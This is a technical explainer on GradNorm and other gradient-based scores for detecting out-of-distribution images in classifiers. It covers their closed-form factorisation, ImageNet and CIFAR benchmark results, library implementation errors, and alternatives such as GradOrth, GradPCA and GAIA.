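Earlier gradient methods expected larger gradients for unfamiliar images, and with a different target that is what the formula gives. Suppose the target is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest, known as a one-hot target. If $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability, the sum of the absolute slopes is then

$$S_{\text{one-hot}}(x) = 2U\,(1-p_{\max}) .$$

The three images now score 1.8, 7.2 and 0.36, so the uncertain image B has the largest gradient. Training drives the probability of the right class toward 1, so the gradient is small on familiar images. With a uniform target, confident outputs produce larger gradients than uncertain ones because they are further from uniform.

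Changing the sign of the one-hot score gives confident images higher scores again, but it also makes a large $U$ lower the score. Huang and colleagues found that both $U$ and $V$ tended to be larger for familiar images on their ImageNet network, so with a uniform target both factors raise the scores of these images. With the reversed one-hot score, a large $U$ instead counteracts the effect of a confident output.

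Huang and colleagues tested the one-hot version with its sign reversed. On SUN, a collection of scene photographs, its FPR95 was about 95%, which is 48.35 percentage points higher than that of the uniform version. The same rate would be expected from guessing.

Lee and AlRegib expected larger gradients on unfamiliar images for a different reason. They argued that a network has to learn new features to represent an unfamiliar image, whereas for a familiar one it only has to connect existing features to a strange label. In their test on a network trained on handwritten digits, the gradients were much larger for photographs and house numbers than for digits. Their argument is mainly about the earlier layers, which extract the features, but the choice of layer doesn't explain the disagreement. When Huang and colleagues used the gradient for the first block of their ImageNet network, familiar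 images still tended to have larger values, with an AUROC of 76.41%. The two experiments used different data, networks and norms, and the direction may depend on any of these, so a user should check it on their own network, ideally with several kinds of unfamiliar image.

### The 2021 ImageNet experiment

Huang and colleagues ran their main test on a ResNetv2-101, a 101-layer network that Google had trained on ImageNet-1K. They used four sets of unfamiliar images. Three contained 10,000 photographs each, one of plants and animals from iNaturalist and two of scenes from SUN and Places. They chose classes for these three sets that did not overlap with ImageNet's. The fourth set, Textures, had 5,640 pictures of surfaces.

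| Score | iNaturalist FPR95 | SUN FPR95 | Places FPR95 | Textures FPR95 | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 | 79.29 |
| ODIN | 62.69 | 71.67 | 76.27 | 81.31 | 72.99 | 82.56 |
| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 | 82.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 | 62.02 |
| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 | 86.31 |

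GradNorm's average FPR95 was more than 16 percentage points lower than that of energy, the next best score. It was still poor, because a threshold that accepted 95% of the ImageNet pictures also accepted more than half of the unfamiliar ones. GradNorm's lead in average AUROC was much smaller, at 86.31% against 82.74% for energy. On Textures, the Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR95 than GradNorm but also a lower AUROC, at 72.10% against 81.07%.

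The competing scores were weaker than those available today. ODIN ran without its pixel shift, because Huang and colleagues found that the shift didn't help on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing on iNaturalist, with an AUROC of 46.33%, and they suspected that it couldn't model 1,000 separate classes well. The nearest-neighbor score and the normalized Mahalanobis distance did not yet exist. The table therefore shows that GradNorm was a strong score in 2021, on this network and these four datasets. It also led on a second network, DenseNet-121.

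Huang and colleagues also tested Lee and AlRegib's method, but trained its separate detector on random noise instead of unfamiliar images. The method's average FPR95 was 70.15%, much worse than GradNorm's. It did better than GradNorm on Textures, at 43.39% against 61.42%, possibly because noise is a better stand-in for textures than for plants or scenery.

### The choice of layer, norm, temperature and network

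Huang and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time on the same network and averaged the results over the same four datasets.

| Version | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Default: last-layer weights, L1 norm, temperature 1 | 54.70 | 86.31 |
| All layers | 69.35 | 81.14 |
| First block only | 73.52 | 76.41 |
| Fourth block only | 65.07 | 85.11 |
| L0.8 norm | 55.80 | 84.84 |
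| L2 norm | 76.83 | 79.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 66.97 | 78.29 |
| Temperature 2 | 55.19 | 86.13 |
| Temperature 4 | 63.06 | 81.62 |

GradNorm detected out-of-distribution images better with gradients from the last layer alone than with those from any single block or the whole network. Using the last layer also takes the least compute, since gradients for earlier layers require a backward pass through the network and have no comparably simple closed form. Adding the other layers made detection worse, probably because the last layer holds only a small share of the weights, so the other layers' gradients make up most of the sum.

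**Norm.** An L$q$ norm raises each absolute value to the power $q$, adds the results and takes the $q$-th root. For the last layer, every such norm still splits into a feature factor and an output factor:

$$\lVert h\rVert_q \cdot \lVert p-u\rVert_q .$$

As $q$ increases, the largest entries count for more. In the limit, only the largest feature and the largest deviation from $1/C$ matter, so the score is practically softmax confidence multiplied by the strongest feature. This version had an average FPR95 of 83.56%, worse than softmax confidence alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that L1 works best because it counts all entries equally.

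The averages combine results that differ greatly between datasets. On Textures, the L0.8 norm had an FPR95 of 33.40%, compared with 61.42% for L1, but on iNaturalist it had 66.25%, compared with 50.03% for L1. L1 is therefore a compromise for this mixture of datasets, and another norm could have done better on a different mixture.

At temperature $T$, the logits are $f_j/T$ before softmax and the score becomes $UV/T$. A low temperature sharpens every output until $V$ is close to its maximum for all images, leaving $U$ as the main source of variation. Consistent with this, average FPR95 was 70.95% at a temperature of 0.0625, almost the same as the 71.00% for $U$ alone.

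At a high temperature, every output is nearly uniform and $V$ shrinks toward zero. Huang and colleagues blame this for the decline in performance, but shrinking all the scores by the same factor would not change their order. The order changes because $V$ starts to measure something else. For large $T$,

$$V \approx \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{C}\sum_j |f_j-\bar f| ,$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean of the logits. The hundreds of logits for classes that have nothing to do with the image now count as much as the top one. The ranking also stops changing once $T$ is large enough, which fits the results: average FPR95 leveled off at about 70.9%.

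The fourth test varied network size, using five networks from the same family with different depths and widths. A network of width 3 has three times as many features in each layer as the standard network.

| Depth | Width | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 56.91 | 84.17 |
| 101 | 1 | 55.84 | 84.63 |
| 50 | 3 | 61.74 | 81.89 |
| 152 | 2 | 61.76 | 81.33 |
| 101 | 3 | 66.20 | 78.89 |

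Detection got worse as the networks got wider. At depth 101, tripling the width raised FPR95 from 55.84% to 66.20%, while going from 50 to 101 layers at the standard width made little difference. Huang and colleagues conclude that GradNorm suits networks of moderate size. But they report no other scores for these five networks, so wider networks may be harder for every detector.

The network of depth 101 and width 1 appears to be the one from the main experiment, but its FPR95 is 55.84% here and 54.70% in the main experiment, a difference of 1.14 percentage points. The L0.8 norm and a temperature of 2 both gave results closer to the default's than that. These tests therefore don't establish that 1 is the best norm order or temperature, but they are clear evidence against the L2 norm and the whole-network gradient.

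### Errors to look for in an implementation

The closed form is the safest implementation, and it works on a whole batch at once. Code that computes gradients has to treat each image separately, because the gradients of different images can cancel if the program sums their losses first. Image A can serve as a test case. With features 4, 3, 2 and 1 and probabilities 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, its score should be 13.2.

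**Binary cross-entropy.** The detector library pytorch-ood contains a version of GradNorm called GradNormKL. According to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl*, it implements the divergence as binary cross-entropy with a target of $1/C$ per class, and the slope for each logit is $p_j - 1/C$. That slope is correct for the divergence but not for this loss. Binary cross-entropy, as PyTorch's *BCELoss* defines it, also contains a term for the probability that each class is wrong:

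$$L = -\sum_j\left[\frac{1}{C}\log p_j + \left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\log(1-p_j)\right].$$

The first term gives the GradNorm gradient, and the second adds to it. Working through softmax, the slope for logit $f_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k} = a_k - p_k\sum_j a_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{p_j-1/C}{1-p_j} .$$

The score is still $U$ times an output factor, but the factor is now the sum of the absolute values of these slopes instead of $V$. This sum is exactly $2V$ when there are two classes, so the ranking stays the same, but with more classes the ranking can change, as two outputs with the same $U$ show.

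| Probabilities | V | Factor with binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.60 |

The first output scores higher than the second with the GradNorm formula but lower with the binary version. The difference grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, an output split evenly between two of them has almost the same $V$ as a fully certain one, but half the binary factor. The binary version therefore behaves more like softmax confidence. It may detect some unfamiliar images better and others worse, but the results of Huang and colleagues don't apply to it. Replacing the loss with the average of $-\log p_j$ over the classes gives the original score.

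Swapping the two distributions in the divergence gives $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$, whose gradient is zero for both a uniform output and a fully certain one. With four classes, the output factor would be 0.34 for the uncertain image B but only 0.27 for an image with 97% confidence in one class and the remaining 3% split equally among the others.

**Averaging too late.** GradNorm averages the gradients over all labels and then takes the norm. If a program instead takes the norm of the gradient for each label and averages the norms, the result for the last-layer weights is

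$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_k 2U(1-p_k) = 2U\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right),$$

and the probabilities drop out completely. Igoe and colleagues compared the two orders on networks for digits, house numbers and small photographs, using last-layer gradients. Average AUROC was 90.6% for GradNorm and 85.0% when they averaged the norms.

**Choice of weights.** GradNormKL uses every layer by default, as does the sample code in *gradient metrics*, from the gradient-metrics library. In the ImageNet experiment, including every layer raised FPR95 by almost 15 percentage points. The example in pytorch-ood's *GradNormKL* restricts the gradient to the last layer by name. Selecting the layer this way also includes the constants $b_j$. Their slopes are $p_j - 1/C$, so with the original loss the score becomes $(U+1)V$. This raises image A's score from 13.2 to 14.52 but makes little difference when $U$ is in the hundreds.

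Some libraries leave out the factor $1/C$ or negate the score. The following values for image A come from applying each library's formula to the last-layer weights.

| Code | Value for image A | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 13.2 | Familiar |
| gradient-metrics | 13.2 | Familiar |
| detectors | 52.8 | Familiar |
| pytorch-ood, GradNormKL | −25.6 | Unfamiliar |
| pytorch-ood, GradNorm | 278.8 | Unfamiliar |

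The `detectors` library sums the losses over the classes instead of averaging them, so its scores are $C$ times as large. This doesn't change the ranking, but a threshold from code that averages won't work. A wrong sign is more serious because it reverses the ranking, which would turn the AUROC of 86.31% from the ImageNet experiment into 13.69%. Research papers, including *DAVIS* (2026), generally keep the original direction, in which a larger GradNorm score means a more familiar image.

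*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm* describes pytorch-ood's GradNorm detector as a simplified form of Lee and AlRegib's method. The detector sets the target to 1 for every class and sums the squared gradients. With that target, the second term of binary cross-entropy disappears, and the loss is exactly $C$ times the one GradNorm needs. For the last-layer weights, the detector therefore ranks images in the reverse order of GradNorm's L2 version. The L2 version had an average AUROC of 79.00% in the ImageNet experiment, so this detector would have scored 21.00% there. Its documentation warns of an AUROC near 50% when the familiar and unfamiliar datasets are similarly complex, and refers users to GradNormKL.

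An unrelated training method is also called *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017). It is for networks that learn several tasks at once, such as estimating depth and labeling objects in the same picture. A task with large gradients can dominate the training, so the method keeps adjusting the weight of each task's loss until all tasks learn at similar rates. It also measures gradient norms, usually at the last layer the tasks share, but it does this during training and doesn't score individual images.

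## Whether the gradient itself does the work

Huang and colleagues defined GradNorm as the size of a gradient, but it equals the product of two sums. Igoe and colleagues conclude that the gradient itself adds nothing. In their view, GradNorm works because it combines the size of the features with the confidence of the output, and other combinations of the two should work just as well.

### Two opposed explanations

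Lee and AlRegib expected larger gradients for unfamiliar images because the network would have to learn new features to represent them. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis. Huang and colleagues expected larger gradients for familiar images because the network's outputs for them are further from uniform. This argument doesn't depend on whether the network has suitable features. Igoe and colleagues note that the two teams still used much the same calculation, the norm of a gradient for a uniform target.

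Huang and colleagues supported the use of the gradient by showing that GradNorm detected unfamiliar images much better than the Kullback–Leibler divergence itself. But the divergence depends only on the output probabilities, while its last-layer gradient also depends on the feature vector. The improvement could therefore come from the features alone. On their ImageNet-1K network, AUROC was 74.65% for the feature factor $U$, 81.66% for the output factor $V$ and 86.31% for the product. Multiplying the factors clearly helped, but they can be multiplied without computing a gradient.

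### Replacing one factor at a time

$V$ is twice the total variation distance between the output and a uniform distribution. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of classes. $V$ is therefore just a measure of confidence, and if confidence is all that GradNorm requires from the output, other measures of it should be able to replace $V$.

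Igoe and colleagues tested this on two groups of datasets. The first was MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Each served in turn as the familiar dataset for a pretrained network, with the other two as unfamiliar data, giving six pairings. The second was the ImageNet benchmark of Huang and colleagues, with the same type of network and the same four unfamiliar datasets. The table shows the average AUROC of four output measures, alone and multiplied by $U$.

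| Output measure | Six small pairings, alone | Six small pairings, times U | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, times U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 93.5 | 90.6 (GradNorm) | 81.6 | 86.4 (GradNorm) |
| Softmax confidence | 93.2 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy | 91.0 | 89.6 | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 93.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 74.8 |

On the small datasets, multiplying by $U$ lowered the average for every measure. $V$ alone did better than GradNorm in five of the six pairings. The exception was the CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, where GradNorm reached 99.5% and $V$ reached 94.8%. The feature factor can therefore help a great deal on a small dataset too, but only if the familiar images have larger features than the unfamiliar ones.

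On ImageNet, $U$ times energy had a higher AUROC than GradNorm on all four unfamiliar datasets, so a score not derived from a gradient can match GradNorm on the benchmark that made it well known. The average lead was only 1.5 percentage points, on a single network, which isn't enough to establish that energy is the better output measure in general.

Multiplying by energy makes the score depend on the overall level of the logits, a drawback that GradNorm avoids. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities and $V$ unchanged, but it turns $U \times \text{energy}$ into $U \times \text{energy} + 10U$, which gives the feature factor more weight. If the energy score is negative, larger features lower the product. Training sets the level of the logits only indirectly, so the balance between the two factors is partly arbitrary.

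Igoe and colleagues also varied the norm of the feature vector, trying 12 versions of $U$ with each of the four output measures. The best of the 48 combinations, the L0.3 norm times energy, had an average AUROC of 91.7%. As they acknowledge, they chose it using the same four datasets on which they report results, so 91.7% probably overestimates performance on new data. The 87.9% is fairer evidence because the L1 norm behind it came from GradNorm rather than this search.

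### ExGrad

If gradients are useful in themselves, a different gradient score should also work. Igoe and colleagues built one called ExGrad. It takes the norm of the gradient for each label first and then averages the norms, weighting each label by the probability that the classifier gives it. For the last-layer weights, the result is

$$\sum_k p_k \cdot 2U(1-p_k) = 2U\left(1-\sum_k p_k^2\right).$$

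The factor in parentheses is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the output differ. It is large for uncertain outputs, so a higher ExGrad value means a less familiar image, and we must flip ExGrad's sign before comparing it with other scores.

ExGrad averaged an AUROC of 92.5% on the six small pairings, better than GradNorm's 90.6%, but only 69.4% on ImageNet, far below GradNorm's 86.4%. Igoe and colleagues do not explain this failure but suspect the larger number of classes. A simpler explanation is the sign change, which makes large features count against an image, as with the reversed one-hot score. On this ImageNet network, familiar images tend to have larger features.

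Two of the small pairings fit this explanation. With the CIFAR-10 network and house numbers, $U$ raised AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5% in GradNorm but lowered it from 94.4% to 91.9% in ExGrad. With the SVHN network and handwritten digits, $U$ lowered AUROC from 81.1% to 73.5% in GradNorm but raised it from 81.3% to 84.0% in ExGrad. The explanation is incomplete, because multiplying the sum of squared probabilities by $U$ with the normal sign also made it perform worse on ImageNet.

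Another variant in the same experiment weights the gradients by the classifier's probabilities but averages them before taking the norm. This average is exactly zero for every image. For the last layer, the slope for class $j$ is $h_i\,(p_j - 1)$ if the label is $j$ and $h_i\,p_j$ otherwise, and weighting by the probabilities gives

$$h_i\left[p_j(p_j-1) + (1-p_j)\,p_j\right] = 0 .$$

Igoe and colleagues nevertheless report an average AUROC of 74.1% for it. Either rounding errors differ between familiar and unfamiliar images, or the code computed something other than the formula. So an AUROC well above 50% on these small datasets is weak evidence that a gradient score works for the reason its formula suggests.

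### The BatchGrad test

Igoe and colleagues also tested the feature-extraction hypothesis directly. They point out that a network doesn't need to learn any features to fit one image to a uniform target. The network only has to change its output for that image, and the loss doesn't penalize errors on other images.

Their BatchGrad score adds such a penalty. It combines the loss for the new image with the losses for one correctly labeled training image $x_c$ from each class:

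$$\sum_k p_k(x)\,\left\lVert \nabla\left(\log p_k(x) + \sum_c \log p_c(x_c)\right)\right\rVert_1 .$$

A network can reduce this combined loss only if it handles the new image and still classifies the familiar ones. The gradient for the last layer detected unfamiliar images better than the gradient for the whole network, with an average AUROC of 92.5% compared with 78.7%. If large gradients indicated missing features, the whole network's gradient should have done better, because the last layer extracts no features.

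The averages overstate this evidence because the gap between the two versions comes from the CIFAR-10 network. On that network, the whole-network version scored 50.5% and 50.2%, about the same as guessing. In the other four pairings, the two versions were practically equal, averaging 92.9% for the whole network and 92.8% for the last layer. The whole-network version may have failed on CIFAR-10 because the training images produced such large gradients that the new image hardly affected the total. The test doesn't support the feature-extraction hypothesis, but it comes close to refuting it only on the CIFAR-10 network.

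### Scores that compare directions

Igoe and colleagues analyse the norm of the last-layer gradient. A norm ignores the gradient's direction, and gradients for earlier layers don't reduce to a similar product of two sums. Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information, and claim only that the information existing methods use is easier to get in other ways. Several later methods try to use more of the gradient.

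*GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of an image's gradient lies in directions typical of known images. To find these directions, it runs a small random sample of known images through the network and applies a singular value decomposition to their feature vectors. It keeps enough of the main directions to account for 97% of the vectors' total squared length. The score for a new image is the L2 norm of its last-layer gradient after projection onto these directions.

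This score also splits into two factors. The last-layer gradient is the product of the feature vector $h$ and the output error $p-t$, and the projection, written as a matrix $P$, affects only the feature vector. With the uniform target $u$, the score is

$$S(x) = \lVert P\,h\,(p-u)^{\top}\rVert_2 = \lVert P h\rVert_2\,\lVert p-u\rVert_2 .$$

GradOrth is thus the L2 version of GradNorm with a projected feature vector, and it needs no backpropagation either. Its only new information comes from the features of the known images. It requires 5 to 10 of these images per class, one decomposition, and storage for the main directions. Using up to 40 images per class on the CIFAR datasets barely changed the results.

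On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, Behpour and colleagues report FPR95 values for GradOrth on the four unfamiliar datasets that average 18.9%, although their own table gives the average as 18.57%. A version of ASH was the best competing score at 22.73%, while GradNorm had 40.29% and energy 58.41%. A version of GradOrth that used every layer did slightly worse, at 20.35%, so adding gradients from the earlier layers did not help here.

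Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, keep the direction of the gradient and discard its length. Their starting point is that in well-trained networks, images of the same class tend to have similar gradients. The gradients of known images therefore lie close to a small space spanned by one average gradient per class. GradPCA computes these class averages, subtracts the overall average and finds the main directions of what remains. The score of a new image is the share of its centered gradient that lies in this space:

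$$S(x) = \frac{\lVert P\,(g-\bar g)\rVert_2}{\lVert g-\bar g\rVert_2},$$

where $g$ is the image's gradient and $\bar g$ is the overall average. If the centered gradient has a length of 3 inside the space and 4 outside it, its total length is 5 and the score is 0.6.

GradPCA takes the gradient of the network's logits instead of a loss. By default, it adds up the logits and uses only the weights of the classifier layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the derivative of their sum with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$ is $h_i$, and the whole gradient consists of copies of the feature vector, one per class. Replacing $g$ with $h$ in the formula gives exactly the same score, so the default version of GradPCA measures the direction of the features.

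Seleznova and colleagues argue that gradients suit this method better than features because they have many more dimensions, so an unfamiliar image is less likely to fall in the familiar space by chance. Copies of the feature vector can't provide that benefit, but gradients for earlier layers might, and they found that the best choice of layers varies between networks. They also prove that an input is unfamiliar if its gradient has any component outside the exact space of familiar gradients. The proof also works for feature vectors, and in practice familiar gradients lie only approximately in a small space.

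The default version needs labeled training images, one pass over them and storage for up to one vector per class. It processed more than 100 ImageNet images per second in the reported tests. An implementation that uses the features directly should be faster.

### Gradients inside the network

*GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients that can't be computed from the last layer alone. A convolutional network produces many feature maps, each a grid of values for different positions in the image. GAIA computes how strongly each value affects the output, which requires backpropagation from the output to the inner layers. Methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction use the same gradients, and Chen, Li and colleagues observed that the explanations these methods produce become disordered for unfamiliar images.

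GAIA has two versions. GAIA-Z counts how many of these gradients are not exactly zero, because unfamiliar images tend to produce fewer zeros. If $z_m$ is the share of nonzero gradients in feature map $m$, the score is

$$S(x) = -\sqrt{\sum_m z_m^2} .$$

Suppose a network has two feature maps. If a familiar image produces nonzero values in 20% of one map and 40% of the other, it scores −0.45. An unfamiliar image with 80% and 90% nonzero values scores −1.20.

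GAIA-A uses the size of the gradients. It differentiates the sum of the log probabilities of all classes, which is GradNorm's loss apart from a constant factor, but with respect to feature maps instead of weights. It replaces $z_m$ with the average gradient of each inner map, divided by the square root of the average gradient at the last layer.

On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z had an average FPR95 of 29.10%, against 74.51% for ReAct, the next best score from another method, and 86.32% for GradNorm. Gradients from earlier layers contributed to this result, since using only the last of the network's four blocks gave 49.97% and adding the third block reduced this to 27.86%. This is the clearest evidence here that gradients can provide information beyond the last layer's features and outputs.

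GAIA did not keep its lead on ImageNet. On the network from the original GradNorm experiment, GAIA-A had an FPR95 of 37.42%, well below GradNorm's 54.70%, but two methods that don't use gradients did better, RankFeat at 36.80% and ASH at 32.18%. Chen, Li and colleagues object that ASH needs careful tuning while GAIA has no settings. But the choice of layers is in practice a setting, since GAIA-A's FPR95 rose to 42.38% when they used all four blocks instead of only the last.

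GAIA needs no known images except to set the threshold. Its main drawback is that every image requires a backward pass through part of the network, although it can process images in batches. It also works less well on vision transformers, which Chen, Li and colleagues attribute to the way these networks encode position. GAIA-Z should work poorly on any network whose activation functions rarely produce slopes of exactly zero.

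### A comparison on two ImageNet networks

Seleznova and colleagues tested all three methods alongside scores that don't use gradients. They used two ImageNet classifiers, one trained only on ImageNet-1K and one pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K and then trained further on ImageNet-1K. The kernel PCA score in the table measures how well the main directions of variation among known images' transformed features describe an image's transformed feature vector.

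| Score | Needs backpropagation | FPR95, ImageNet-1K only | AUROC, ImageNet-1K only | FPR95, pretrained | AUROC, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | No | 56.64 | 83.85 | 77.80 | 67.60 |
| Nearest neighbor | No | 75.86 | 61.31 | 67.15 | 72.97 |
| DICE | No | 29.36 | 91.72 | 84.38 | 70.58 |
| Kernel PCA | No | 60.11 | 78.65 | 56.07 | 78.77 |
| GradOrth | No, for the last layer | 34.97 | 90.34 | 95.88 | 66.08 |
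| GradPCA | No, in the default version | 36.62 | 90.22 | 66.22 | 82.10 |
| GAIA-A | Yes | 47.77 | 87.85 | 93.67 | 47.42 |
| GAIA-Z | Yes | 75.03 | 72.72 | 84.63 | 68.71 |

DICE performed best on the first network. On the pretrained network, GradPCA had the highest AUROC in the table, but kernel PCA had the lowest FPR95. GradOrth's AUROC dropped from 90.34% to 66.08%, and GAIA-A's from 87.85% to below 50%. The two networks also differ in depth, so pretraining may not be the only cause of these changes.

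Seleznova and colleagues ran GradOrth in their own code and had an interest in GradPCA doing well, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. They also left GradNorm out of the comparison. Still, whether a method used gradients did not predict how well it did on either network.

### What to try first

Someone choosing a score can look at which quantities it uses and ignore whether its name or derivation involves a gradient. A single forward pass gives $U$, $V$, softmax confidence and energy, so testing each alone and in combination takes almost no extra compute. Testing $U$ alone on several kinds of unfamiliar image is the most informative. If its AUROC is below 50%, unfamiliar images tend to have larger features than familiar ones, and multiplying by $U$ is likely to make detection worse.

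Separating $U$ and $V$ also helps in judging claims about GradNorm. If someone says that gradients protect the score against class imbalance, for example, a test can show whether the protection comes from $U$, from $V$ or from their combination.

GradOrth and the default GradPCA are alternatives to the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores, since they too compare an image's features with those of known images. They are worth trying when such images are available, and a direct implementation doesn't need to compute gradients. Of the three methods, only GAIA needs backpropagation in its standard form. The extra computation is easiest to justify for a convolutional network trained from scratch on a small dataset, where GAIA's advantage was largest. Even then, it is justified only if GAIA also beats the faster scores on the user's own network.

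## Comparing scores across datasets

A score that works well on one set of unfamiliar images can fail on another, even with the same classifier. Published rankings therefore depend on which test images the researchers chose, and several popular test sets contain many pictures of classes the classifier was trained on.

### How a benchmark is built

To build a benchmark, researchers train a classifier on a dataset of known classes, then freeze it so that every score is computed from the same features and logits. They collect several sets of unfamiliar images, remove classes that overlap with the known ones, and compute each score on the known test images and on every unfamiliar set. They calculate AUROC and FPR95 separately for each unfamiliar set. The headline result is usually an unweighted average over the sets, so a set of 5,000 images counts as much as one of 50,000.

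In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of OpenOOD v1.5, for example, Zhang and colleagues trained on all 50,000 training images, set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning and tested on the other 9,000. Their near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs from which they removed 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR. They kept another 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images, from 20 separate classes, for tuning. The far-OOD sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, and they removed 1,305 overlapping images from the scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection, so a score can't easily separate them by image quality or style.

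For ImageNet-1K, the known test images are 45,000 of the 50,000 validation images. The two near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-checked images. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, which is drawn from Open Images.

Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 values are not comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, though their AUROC values are.

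AUROC values from different papers often come from different tests. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the setups of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some papers used datasets of shrunken photographs with visible resizing artifacts, which a detector can pick up without using any information about the classes. OpenOOD excludes those datasets.

### What an average hides

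The four unfamiliar sets in the 2021 ImageNet test differ widely in content. The iNaturalist pictures come from 110 classes in a collection of 859,000 photographs of more than 5,000 species. SUN has more than 130,000 photographs of 397 kinds of scene, and Places is another scene collection. The test uses 50 classes from SUN and 50 from Places. Textures covers 47 patterns, such as stripes. Because two of the four sets show scenes, scenes make up half of the average.

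The Mahalanobis distance had the highest average FPR95 of the five scores in that test but the lowest on Textures, so the ranking depends on the mixture of images. If textures made up more than about 45% of the unfamiliar inputs, with the rest divided equally between the other three sets, the Mahalanobis distance would do better than energy. Above about 81%, it would also do better than GradNorm.

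The best score changed from dataset to dataset more often in another test by Huang and colleagues. They trained a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers, cropped LSUN scenes, whole Places365 scenes, and the Textures dataset. The table gives FPR95.

| Score | House numbers | LSUN crops | Places365 | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 66.09 | 37.73 | 70.05 | 68.23 | 60.53 |
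| ODIN | 55.52 | 2.32 | 45.86 | 52.78 | 39.12 |
| Energy | 49.80 | 3.86 | 46.48 | 58.67 | 39.70 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.91 | 9.66 | 89.24 | 28.83 | 37.16 |
| GradNorm | 17.76 | 0.23 | 57.85 | 37.71 | 28.39 |

GradNorm had the best average by almost nine percentage points. But on Places365, ODIN and energy both accepted fewer unfamiliar images than it did, and its AUROC of 85.20% was slightly below the 85.99% of plain softmax confidence. The Mahalanobis distance had the second-best average, although it accepted nine out of ten scenes. The averages in the last column are therefore a poor basis for choosing a score when the unfamiliar images are expected to be scenes.

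### GradNorm on small and large datasets

OpenOOD reports much weaker results for GradNorm on small images. The table shows average AUROC. The CIFAR and ImageNet-200 results are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet-1K results come from a single ResNet-50.

| Known dataset | Unfamiliar inputs | Softmax confidence | Energy | Nearest neighbor | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
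| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03 | 87.58 | 90.64 | 54.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73 | 91.21 | 92.96 | 57.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76 | 79.77 | 82.40 | 69.14 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34 | 82.50 | 81.57 | 72.75 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13 | 90.86 | 93.16 | 84.26 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.02 | 75.89 | 71.10 | 72.96 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.23 | 89.47 | 90.18 | 90.25 |

On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, GradNorm reached 70.13%, against 80.27% for softmax confidence and 80.91% for energy.

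GradNorm performed close to chance on CIFAR-10, where only one post-hoc method in the benchmark did worse. On ImageNet-1K, it was slightly ahead of the other three scores for far-OOD inputs but behind ReAct (93.67%) and ASH (95.74%). For near-OOD inputs, it did worse than both softmax confidence and energy. No method in the benchmark was best on every dataset. ReAct and ASH were strong on ImageNet and weaker on CIFAR, while nearest neighbors showed roughly the opposite pattern.

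The feature factor $U$ probably explains much of GradNorm's failure on CIFAR-10. Suppose a ten-class network has 99% confidence in a familiar image and 90% in an unfamiliar one, with the remaining probability spread evenly. The output factor $V$ is 1.78 for the familiar image and 1.60 for the unfamiliar one. Softmax confidence ranks the two images correctly, but GradNorm reverses the order if the unfamiliar image's features have a 12% larger sum. Zhang and colleagues don't report $U$ separately, so this explanation is an inference.

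GradNorm's AUROC averaged 93.12% on the CIFAR-10 network of Huang and colleagues and 90.6% on the digit, house-number and CIFAR-10 networks of Igoe and colleagues, so small datasets alone don't cause the failure. The choice of unfamiliar images doesn't explain the conflict either. House numbers, Textures and Places365 appear in both the OpenOOD far-OOD group and the 2021 test by Huang and colleagues. GradNorm averaged 90.87% on these three sets in the 2021 test, but it can't have averaged more than 76.7% on them in OpenOOD, even if its AUROC on the fourth set, handwritten digits, was zero.

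Results in two other papers differ even more. *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports an AUROC of 57.56% for GradNorm on CIFAR-100, using a 40-layer Wide ResNet. Behpour and colleagues report 88.76%, also with CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and the same six unfamiliar datasets. Most of that difference must come from the network, its training or the code.

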